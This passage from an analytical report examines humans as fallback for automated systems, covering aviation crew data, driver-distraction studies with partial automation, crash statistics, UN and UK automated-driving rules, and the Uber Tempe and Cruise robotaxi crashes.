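In 2013 an FAA-sponsored working group set up by two aviation safety bodies, PARC and CAST, published a review of how crews use autopilots and related systems. Its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* draws on accidents, incidents, ordinary flights and interviews with manufacturers, airlines and training organisations. The group found that pilots frequently reduce safety risks and that "the aviation system is designed to rely on that mitigation". Pilots also managed equipment malfunctions successfully in normal operations, but could struggle if they did not know the system well enough or if no checklist fitted the failure. The group noted that very few data sources record such successes.

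One partial exception is the line operations safety audit, in which a trained observer with flying expertise watches a crew on a normal flight. The observer notes threats, such as bad weather or a faulty instrument, the crew's errors, and how the crew handled both. Holbrook and colleagues point out that these audits have detailed codes for threats and errors but record good performance only in unstructured notes. The audits also tend to miss what pilots do to prevent threats. Crews may also be more careful than usual when someone is watching.

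Holbrook and colleagues take one figure from the working group's report: on 20 per cent of flights, the crew has to intervene because of an aircraft malfunction. The figure probably comes from line observations. Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, used it in what he called a thought experiment. He began with Boeing's worldwide count of 244 million jet departures and 388 accidents between 2007 and 2016, attributed 80 per cent of the accidents to human error, and applied the 20 per cent to the flights that ended safely:

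| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Human error, or a malfunction that pilots managed | 310 | 48,799,922 |
| Neither | 78 | 195,199,690 |

On these figures, pilots managed about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident that involved human error. Holbrook argued that a safety analysis based only on errors leaves out almost everything pilots do.

The comparison does not show that pilots prevented 48.8 million accidents. The working group defined a malfunction as any equipment that fails to work or works improperly, which could include many minor faults. The two cells in the top row count different things, because a pilot can make a fatal error on an aircraft that has nothing wrong with it. Holbrook also applied a rate from one set of observed flights to flights worldwide, and applied an error rate from a 2001 review of civil and military accidents to a later decade of civil jets.

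Nobody has measured what share of malfunctions would have ended in an accident if no pilot had intervened. If it is 1 in 10,000, pilots prevented about 4,900 accidents in the decade, compared with the 310 that involved their errors. If it is 1 in a million, they prevented about 49. At 1 in 157,000, pilots would have prevented as many accidents as involved their errors. The count also leaves out the times pilots dealt with weather, traffic or unexpected behaviour by the autopilot, so it could understate their contribution as well as exaggerate it.

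Flight recorders offer a more direct way to find successes. Holbrook's team analyzed 1,000 flights, half of which had flown too fast at 1,000 ft on the approach. An algorithm identified patterns that tended to precede the excessive speed, and the team then looked for the same patterns in the flights that stayed within the limit. On one of these, the pilot had reset the selected speed in time, though the recorders can't show what the pilot was thinking. With enough flights, this method could estimate how often crews correct a developing problem, but this sample can't provide that estimate because the researchers chose half the flights for being too fast.

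Records of ordinary flights can show whether a deviation from published procedure that investigators find after an accident is also common on safe flights. Researchers examined more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports and found that only 12.4 per cent kept fully to the published arrival path. Some of the others may have had good reasons, such as avoiding a storm. Since most safe flights deviate from the path, finding the same deviation in an accident is weak evidence about its cause. The crews in the BEA's 13 airspeed events also survived without following the official procedure.

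### What drivers do when the car is steering

Several research teams have used in-car cameras to record people driving partially automated cars on public roads. Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, gave ten people a Tesla Model S for a week of commuting on a busy interstate. The drivers spent 74 per cent of their glance time on the road ahead and 13 per cent on the instrument panel. Their longest single glances away from the road, and their longest runs of such glances, lasted longer with Autopilot on than with it off.

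In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) studied 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off themselves in non-critical situations. Drivers' glances away from the road were longer before they switched it off than afterwards. Their most frequent glances away were down or at the central screen, for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22 per cent of these lasted more than 2 seconds. They did not compensate with longer looks at the road. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, 16 Tesla owners began to look away for longer as soon as they engaged Autopilot, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 per cent.

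These comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of automation from the driver's choice of when to use it. Drivers may switch it on because the road is easy or because they want to do something else.

Other researchers followed drivers as they got used to the technology. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent ten people a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, and found that they became more distracted the longer they used it. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers. An earlier version of that paper, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, reports how much of their time on limited-access roads the drivers spent on distracting tasks,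 such as using a phone or the central screen, eating or grooming:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Driving by hand, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

Groups A and B started out more careful with Pilot Assist than without it and ended up less careful. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. But groups A and B used Pilot Assist so little in the later weeks that a few long distractions could account for much of their increase in distraction, and group A's increase was not statistically significant. The groups also differed in other ways. Volvo had updated the software between groups, which made the steering assistance cut out less often,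 and group C drove more. The researchers had also stressed the system's limits when training groups A and B, and its benefits when training group C.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) carries a correction stating that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month of Pilot Assist as at the beginning. In the later analysis of the same group, the odds after a month were instead 17 times as high as in manual driving, and about ten times as high as in the first two weeks. Even then, the drivers had both hands off the wheel for only 6.2 per cent of their time with Pilot Assist, up from 0.5 per cent.

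Together, these small studies are stronger evidence of distraction than any one of them alone, because different teams found it in different cars. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Gershon, Haus and colleagues, 2025), the study of alerts that Homendy described, supports the same conclusion. It followed 14 people new to partial automation through a month with a Tesla Model 3. Participants in these studies generally know about the cameras, which probably makes them behave better than usual.

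None of this measures whether drivers take over successfully when they have to. The 29 Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist for 31.5 hours in all, or roughly 2,000 miles. That is far too little driving to expect a crash, so measuring crash rates requires data from whole fleets.

### Whether partial automation reduces crashes

In *Convenience or safety system?*, a study for the IIHS, Cicchino (2024) compared police-reported crashes per mile among Nissan Rogues and BMWs with different equipment, using records from 17 US states. Some cars had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention, which intervene briefly when a crash is near. Others also had partial automation. Cicchino counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent and adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the state and the model year.

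| Crash rate with partial automation, compared with crash-avoidance features alone | Limited-access roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end crashes | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Nissan, lane departures | 25% lower | 31% lower |
| BMW, lane departures | 11% lower, not significant | No significant difference |

Something about these cars or their owners, other than Nissan's system, must explain at least part of the difference in crashes in the left-hand column. The Nissans with the system did at least as well on slow local roads, where it works only behind another vehicle and drivers seldom use it. The people who paid for the option may have been more careful, or their cars may have had better headlights, since the gap in lane departures was widest in the dark.

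The size of the effect is suspicious too. Cicchino knew which cars had the system but not when drivers were using it. If the risk is otherwise the same whether the system is on or off, then

*reduction in crash rate = share of miles with the system on × reduction while it is on*

Cicchino cites a field study in which Volvo drivers used partial automation for an average of 8 to 20 per cent of their miles on limited-access roads. Even if a system used for 20 per cent of miles prevented every crash while it was on, it could reduce the crash rate by only 20 per cent, less than the 26 per cent in the table.

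The same dilution makes a benefit hard to detect. A system that halved the risk while engaged would reduce the overall crash rate by only 10 per cent at that level of use. The BMW result is compatible with anything from 32 per cent fewer crashes to 17 per cent more, so it does not rule out such a benefit or a modest harm. The NTSB summarised the study as finding that Level 2 systems did not lower crash rates after controls for factors such as headlight ratings. This overstates the evidence, because Cicchino had no data on which basic headlights each car had.

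Other studies also found little benefit. Insurance claims for the same Nissans and BMWs fell no further when partial automation was added to emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. A study of General Motors cars found no meaningful difference in crash risk between those with the company's Super Cruise system and those without it. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS (2024), called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". However, Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions, which is some evidence of a benefit.

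Some manufacturers disagree. Tesla has promoted its system as a safety improvement and published lower crash rates for driving with Autopilot than for driving with only its active safety features. The difficulty is that people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which are safer per mile anyway. In 2021, interstates carried 26 per cent of US traffic but had only 10 per cent of the crashes. The crash rate per mile on interstates was therefore

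*(10 ÷ 26) ÷ (90 ÷ 74) = 0.32*

times the rate on other roads. A feature that did nothing at all, used only on interstates, would appear to cut crashes by 68 per cent. According to Cicchino, when Goodall (2024) adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of motorway driving, the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

Adjusting for road type still leaves other differences. Drivers use these systems less on sharper curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road. The cars' owners may also differ from other drivers in age, income or caution. A convincing comparison would need crash rates for the same drivers on the same kinds of road, with a record of when the system was on.

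### What the federal crash reports count

US regulators have collected reports of crashes involving Level 2 systems since July 2021. A standing order from NHTSA requires manufacturers to report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag or required a tow. The 30-second window stops manufacturers from leaving out a crash because the automation switched off just before impact, but it also means that a report does not imply the automation was at fault.

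By December 2025, Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports, about 85 per cent of the total. The next two manufacturers had 99 and 60, and Ford had 35. It would be easy to conclude that Teslas are by far the most dangerous cars with partial automation, but the number of reports depends on three things:

*reports = miles with the system on × crashes per mile × share of crashes the manufacturer learns of*

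The database contains only the result. Tesla's cars may have driven more miles with the system engaged than other manufacturers' cars, although those manufacturers have also sold many cars with the technology. The NTSB cites a study of nine large manufacturers, not including Tesla, which found that 54 per cent of their 2023 model-year cars had lane centring.

The manufacturers differ most visibly in how they learn of crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and 83 per cent of its reports came from this data. Ford's data programmes were not designed to find these crashes and do not transmit whether an airbag has gone off. At most two of Ford's 35 reports came from these programmes. Ford found out about the Philadelphia crash only when NTSB investigators contacted it about a month later.

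We estimate from the NTSB's percentages that, without the reports that came from automatic data, Tesla would have roughly 420 and all the others together about 320, so Tesla's share would fall from 85 to about 56 per cent. Automatic reporting therefore accounts for much of the imbalance, but the lower share is not a corrected measure of risk, because Tesla would have heard about some of those crashes in other ways. The NTSB accepted that differences between the systems might contribute, but thought that the gap was large enough to suggest another cause and that crashes involving Level 2 systems were probably underreported.

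Better reporting would correct the crash count but not the selection effect, because the order does not cover cases where a driver notices a stopped car and brakes in time.

### Where ordinary trips and accidents disagree

The driving studies are consistent with the crash investigations' findings about attention. Even drivers who do not crash look away for longer when the car is steering, and they learn how to satisfy its alerts. In aviation, the working group found weaknesses that also appear in the accidents, including mode confusion, poor manual handling after the automation hands over, and reluctance to intervene. These findings are not fully independent of the accident record, because the group drew partly on accident and incident reports.

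Accident reports describe crews missing warnings and misreading faults, while records of ordinary flights suggest that crews manage malfunctions all the time. Both can be true if most malfunctions are familiar. Suppose that only 1 malfunction in 100,000 has no checklist, and that crews fail in half of those cases. Across Holbrook's 48.8 million malfunctions, crews would still succeed 99.9995 per cent of the time, but there would be 244 accidents. The average success rate across all malfunctions is therefore a very poor measure of how crews perform in the rare emergencies where the human fallback matters most.

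Cameras record distraction among drivers using partial automation, but crash rates show no clear increase. A distracted driver crashes only if a hazard the car cannot handle appears while the driver is looking away, which is rare on any one trip. Partial automation may also prevent about as many crashes as it causes, or people may use it too little for either effect to show. The available data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Even an unchanged crash rate would not show that drivers are a reliable fallback, because the rate depends on the car's performance as well as theirs.

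## What driving standards require: a human fallback or a minimal risk condition

Records of ordinary trips do not show how reliably drivers act as a fallback, so driving standards were written without that evidence. When a car reaches the limit of its operational design domain, the standards allow either a person to take over or the car to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The main UN rule for Level 3 cars requires the car to try handing control to a person first and, if nobody responds, to bring itself to something close to a minimal risk condition.

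### How SAE divides the fallback

SAE International's taxonomy, J3016, defines these roles but imposes no requirements. A Level 3 feature keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after asking its fallback-ready user to take over, and the user then either drives on or stops the car. To count as Level 4, a feature must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself whenever it needs one. A feature that can pull onto a clear hard shoulder, but needs a person where there is no shoulder, is still Level 3.

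A Level 4 car may prompt someone in the driver's seat to take over, but it must remain safe whether or not they do. Its designers may block a takeover to reduce the risk of a crash, or delay one until the car is through a tight bend. A Level 3 car must give up control when the user asks for it, because the user may have noticed a broken part that the automation does not monitor.

Level 3 expects the user to be receptive, meaning able to turn their attention reliably to a signal. SAE compares this to noticing a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, which people can do without watching either. The signal can be a takeover request or an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to the left. SAE does not expect the user to notice if the glass falls out of a door mirror. A user who has fallen asleep is no longer receptive but still counts as the fallback-ready user, so a Level 3 car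 can formally have a human fallback when no one is ready to take over.

Two kinds of event call for the fallback: system failures and exits from the domain. A system failure is a malfunction in part of the automation or the vehicle, as when a radar sensor stops detecting objects reliably. The car exits the domain when everything still works but the conditions have changed, as when a traffic jam clears and the feature works only in traffic jams. It can then keep driving for a while or stop itself. A system failure may affect the part needed to stop the car, so a Level 4 car needs backups such as a second computer or power supply.

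SAE relies on the automation to determine when changed conditions require a fallback. In its example, a car that needs visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they are obscured. It steers by other means, such as a digital map or the vehicle ahead, until the lines reappear. When they vanish again for longer, the car issues a takeover request. Relying on the automation is sensible because weather and road markings change all the time, but it offers no protection, at any level of automation, when the system fails to detect that it has left the conditions it was designed for.

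### UN Regulation 157 step by step

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h.

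The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand, and when the car must issue one depends on the cause. For a planned event, meaning one known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the demand must come early enough that the car can stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. The same applies to any failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation.

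The car then follows a fixed sequence. The stopping time in the table assumes the car holds 130 km/h until the manoeuvre begins and then brakes at 4 m/s², the most it should normally use under the regulation.

| Time since the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, shuts off entertainment on its own displays and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include one the driver can feel |
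| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins a minimum risk manoeuvre and switches on its hazard lights |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a standstill |
| After stopping | Switches the system off and stays put until someone drives it away |

The same assumptions show how much notice a planned event needs. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the demand must come at least

*36.1 × 10 + 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 524 metres*

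before the exit. At 60 km/h, the distance is 201 metres. A map can easily provide that much warning.

An unplanned event may be much closer, so the regulation does not leave the driver to deal with it during those 10 seconds. The car must keep driving throughout the transition and avoid collisions itself, braking as hard as it can if necessary. If another vehicle cuts in at a steady, slower speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a crash whenever

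*time to collision > speed difference ÷ 12 + 0.35*

with the speed difference in metres per second and the time in seconds. For a difference of 10 metres per second, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, less than half the average takeover time in experiments. No plausible human fallback could act in time, and the regulation does not ask for one.

The regulation also requires the car to check that a driver is available. It must issue a transition demand if the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. After a driver falls asleep, the automation could therefore keep driving for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55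 seconds before it begins to stop the car, even if it starts that manoeuvre as early as the rule normally allows. At 130 km/h, the car would cover about 2 kilometres in that time.

Several other provisions address failures seen in Level 2 cars. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any operating speed, which the Ford Mach-E's cruise control was not designed to do at high speeds. It can be switched on only on suitable roads, a limit Tesla did not build into Autopilot. Pressing the accelerator firmly triggers a transition demand, whereas George McGee's Tesla kept steering while he held the pedal down. When the system switches off, it must not automatically drop into a lesser mode that still steers or controls the speed. The Mach-E did this above 80 mph, and prohibiting it removes a common source of mode confusion.

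Under Regulation 157, then, the driver's main job is to continue the journey. If the driver misses a request to take over, the car should stop, which is inconvenient and may be dangerous but is much better than continuing uncontrolled.

The machine fallback is weakest after a severe failure, such as the loss of an electronic control unit. The regulation allows for the system being unable to meet its requirements in that case. The car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately, but it must also try to hand control safely to the driver. The driver is therefore most needed when the system is least able to give them time to take over. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants.

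### Driver assistance under Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, treats as SAE Level 2. The driver remains responsible throughout, so a transition demand would make little sense for these systems.

The two regulations therefore use driver monitoring for different purposes. A Level 3 car must detect whether the driver could respond within seconds, so it can allow the driver to read. A Level 2 car must detect whether the driver is following the road now, which is harder to measure, as the BlueCruise crashes showed. The two kinds of car may feel almost identical to the driver on a quiet motorway, but the legal difference is large, so the driver has to know which system is on.

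The question of a human fallback does not arise for vehicles that need no driver. The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles exempts them from driver availability monitoring and leaves the approval of other automated vehicles to Regulation 157.

### The new UN regulation on automated driving

Regulation 157 covers one kind of feature on one kind of road. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-rules forum, WP.29, adopted a much broader regulation on automated driving systems, including driverless ones. The vote took place on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists the adopted text as Regulation 185 and records late changes to its fallback requirements.

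The regulation is not yet in force. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July gives them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027. UN News (2026) had expected it to take effect sooner, in roughly a month.

The UN's global technical regulation (GTR) for automated driving systems (ADS) keeps both kinds of fallback. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from a vehicle-security company, explains that the rules separate features that need a fallback user from those that do not. If a fallback user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". The automated system therefore backs up the human here too, across a far wider range of vehicles and roads.

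Regulation 157 prescribes specific times and braking rates, while the new text relies more on the manufacturer's argument that the vehicle is safe. Session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe an approach based on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in service and a safety case, with less weight on pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The closely related global technical regulation sets no single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

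This flexibility suits a rule meant to cover everything from motorway features to driverless shuttles, since no single time budget could fit them all. It also makes the quality of the fallback depend on how well the manufacturer argues its case and how closely the authorities check it. Some of the detail is unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal to delete an explanatory passage because the working group had not fully explored how fallbacks might differ between the two kinds of feature.

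### Britain's user-in-charge

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it or its surroundings so as to intervene immediately. This requirement excludes Level 2 systems, however capable they are.

Some approved features will need a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so. While the feature is driving, this person is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, but remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance. If the car issues a transition demand, the immunity lasts through a transition period and then ends, whether or not the person has taken over.

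The Act requires approval conditions that give the user enough time to prepare and take control, but it does not fix the length of that period. Like Regulation 157, it also provides for users who do not respond. The conditions must make the vehicle deal safely with a user who fails to take control.

The immunity partly remedies what Madeleine Clare Elish called the moral crumple zone, because it protects users from legal blame for what the car did before it signalled them to take over. The protection is weaker after the transition period, when a user who has taken the wheel but does not yet understand the traffic is legally the driver. Much will therefore depend on how long the approved periods are. In 2025 the British government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

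### The position in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Regulation 157. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA relies mainly on enforcement and defect investigations once the cars are on the road, as Consumer Reports (2026) explained in comments to the agency. States decide whether automated cars may operate on their roads.

The United States takes part in the UN's work through a separate treaty, the 1998 Agreement, which produces global technical regulations. When WP.29 establishes one, each party is expected to begin a process for adopting all or part of it, or to explain in writing why it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The global regulation on automated driving therefore puts some pressure on the United States to act but does not itself bind American carmakers.

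Consumer Reports supported much of the draft but doubted that its central benchmark, the safety of a "competent and careful human driver", was usable without objective criteria. It also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if nobody independent assessed them. Its data proposals would fill some gaps in current federal crash reports by requiring companies to state whether the system was outside its domain, whether it had prompted a person to intervene or begun a minimal risk condition, and how many miles it had driven. Researchers could then start to calculate handover failure rates instead of counting crashes.

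US rules are moving in a different direction. On 26 June 2026, two days after the UN vote, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, its proposed programme for overseeing automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). That day it also proposed changes to the federal brake standard, which dates from 1995.

### The argument over Level 3

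Supporters of Level 3 can point out that it lets carmakers introduce automation gradually. A Level 4 feature needs a safe way to end the trip from anywhere in its domain, whereas a Level 3 feature can begin with slow motorway traffic, where hazards are simpler and crashes less severe, and expand as its makers learn. The speed limit in Regulation 157 rose in this way, from 60 to 130 km/h.

A person can also drive the car through places where stopping might block an ambulance or cause a second collision. In one of SAE's examples, emergency crews at a serious crash are sending motorway traffic off at an exit. The car prompts its user to take over, and the user follows the crews' directions. In another, the user steers around a crash scene that the automation cannot handle. Driverless cars also need human judgement in such situations, but they get it from remote assistants, who may have a poorer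 view of the scene.

Critics object that Level 3 invites people to stop paying attention and then depends on them when conditions become difficult. Waymo, then Google's self-driving car project, reached this view after testing a motorway feature on employees in 2013. Cameras showed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at speed. John Krafcik later said, when he was Waymo's chief executive, that people struggled to take over because they had lost awareness of context. The company abandoned features that relied on a handover and concentrated on cars that need no driver. Volvo also planned for a time to skip Level 3, which it considered unsafe.

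The Waymo test is better evidence against Level 2 than against Level 3, because the employees were supposed to be watching the road. A Level 3 user may look away. If the user doesn't respond to a request to take over, a car that meets Regulation 157 will keep driving for at least 10 seconds in most cases and then stop. This answers the simplest version of the objection, that a distracted driver will miss the request and crash.

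A driver who responds quickly but badly may be more dangerous than one who does not respond at all, because the system is still working and would stop the car if the driver did nothing. Regulation 157 allows the system to switch off once the driver is holding the wheel and appears attentive, for example by looking mainly at the road. Experiments on takeovers show that drivers can do both while still working out what the traffic is doing. The regulation therefore protects well against drivers who do not respond, but much less well against those who take over before they understand the situation.

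Level 3 with a reliable machine fallback seems easier to defend than Level 2 without one, at least on motorways. Its remaining risks come from severe failures, poor takeovers and undetected exits from the conditions the system was designed for. Undetected exits are not a reason to prefer Level 4, because a Level 4 car that misses a hazard has no attentive driver either.

### Which carmakers have sold Level 3

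Few carmakers have put Level 3 systems on sale, and those holding back give mostly commercial or legal reasons. Audi announced a traffic-jam feature for its A8 in 2017 but never activated it for customers and dropped it in 2020, citing the lack of a settled legal framework. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons with a Level 3 traffic-jam system in Japan from March 2021.

Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, initially for speeds up to 60 km/h, and later offered it in California and Nevada. It raised the system's maximum speed in Germany to 95 km/h in 2025. It left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class in January 2026, and German press reports attributed this to weak demand and high costs. BMW introduced a similar feature on its 7 Series in Germany in 2024. Stellantis developed a Level 3 system but did not launch it, and in August 2025 said that market demand was limited.

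By contrast, China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 models in December 2025, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand, for restricted use on certain roads in Chongqing and Beijing.

These decisions are weak evidence of whether people make a safe fallback. A Level 3 car needs expensive sensors and backup systems to meet rules such as Regulation 157, yet the early versions worked only in slow motorway traffic. Many buyers could reasonably prefer a cheaper Level 2 system that works on more roads. If so, the market is favouring the system that requires more attention from the driver and provides less protection when that attention lapses.

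### Whether a stop in a live lane counts as minimal risk

Every rule that makes the car the backup for a human driver depends on the car reaching a safe state, but the standards disagree on what that state is. SAE allows a Level 4 car to reach a minimal risk condition by stopping "within its current travel path", which could mean the middle lane of a motorway. A commentary published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term "minimal risk condition" ambiguous.

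SAE uses two terms for what may be the same stop. If a Level 4 system stops the car in its lane as part of its fallback, the car has reached a "minimal risk condition". If a Level 3 user ignores a request to take over and the vehicle then stops in its lane, SAE calls this a "failure mitigation strategy", which is not part of the fallback. The distinction depends on which component stopped the car and why, but it makes no difference to a driver approaching from behind.

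Regulation 157 requires the car to choose the stopping area that minimises risk as far as the circumstances allow, such as the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the car's own lane. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. The regulation thus treats a stop in lane as more acceptable in a slow traffic jam than at motorway speed. A car that can change lanes may still stop in its own lane if moving over would be more dangerous or a fault prevents it.

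A draft amendment to the new UN global regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in the regulation's test requirements with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is more accurate because a car that stops in a live lane may still be in serious danger, even if stopping there was the least bad option. In April 2026, SAE pointed out in a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that the text still did not define an unsafe place to stop or require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reached its mitigated risk condition in one.

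The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, in which Fords hit cars standing in live motorway lanes, show why it matters where an automated car stops. A car that stops in a live lane has completed its fallback, but another car's automation may fail to detect it. Sometimes a live lane is the best available place to stop, so a standard has to allow it. The standard should still count the stop as a hazard and require a report, because otherwise a manufacturer could record a successful fallback every time its cars blocked a motorway.

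## Machine fallback in cars and aircraft

Regulation 157 makes the car the backup for a driver who does not respond. Driverless cars and some aircraft already use automatic systems to make a situation safe, with mixed results. One such system has pulled fighter jets out of dives when their pilots could not. Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, have stopped and blocked ambulances, and one badly injured a pedestrian by moving when it should have stayed still.

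### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator sat in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian.

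The software predicted where an object would go from its type and past movement. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the record of past movement and started again. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected her and classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
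| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classed her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classed her as "other", partly in the lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Disengaged as the operator began to steer |

Uber called the one-second pause "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder or more suddenly than the system normally allowed. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to act, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the car braked if it could still prevent the collision within its normal limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. Uber designed the system this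 way because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

The pause was costly. The car travelled about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds, and its speed after braking over that distance would have been

*impact speed = √(initial speed² − 2 × braking × distance)*

If the car had braked at 7 m/s², the most the system allowed, and the brakes had taken full effect at once, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph instead of 39. But Uber also limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s² per second. With that limit, the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph, so removing the pause alone would have helped little.

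The car had Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off during automated driving. The two systems could not run together because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results were promising, but they probably overstate the system's performance because the simulation assumed perfect sensors. After the crash, Uber made the two systems work together and let its own software brake to reduce the severity of a collision.

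Until then, Uber relied mainly on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in an emergency. Under Uber's procedures, she was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. That night, she looked down towards the console, where she had put her phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for her to take over.

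The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. ABC15 reported that the plea agreement would reduce the charge to a misdemeanour if she completed its terms. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber.

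The outcome resembles the moral crumple zone that Elish described, though Vasquez had a clearer duty and a simpler task than the pilots of Air France 447, since she only had to watch the road. But Uber's system withheld braking in an emergency and relied on one person in a monotonous monitoring job to respond. Uber could have expected this kind of lapse from decades of research on attention.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

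A car with nobody inside also needs a way to respond to a collision. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed what happened next, using two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped in less than two seconds, with her underneath. It should have stayed there, but its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and about a twentieth of a second after stopping it began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's motion. Without the wheel slip, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

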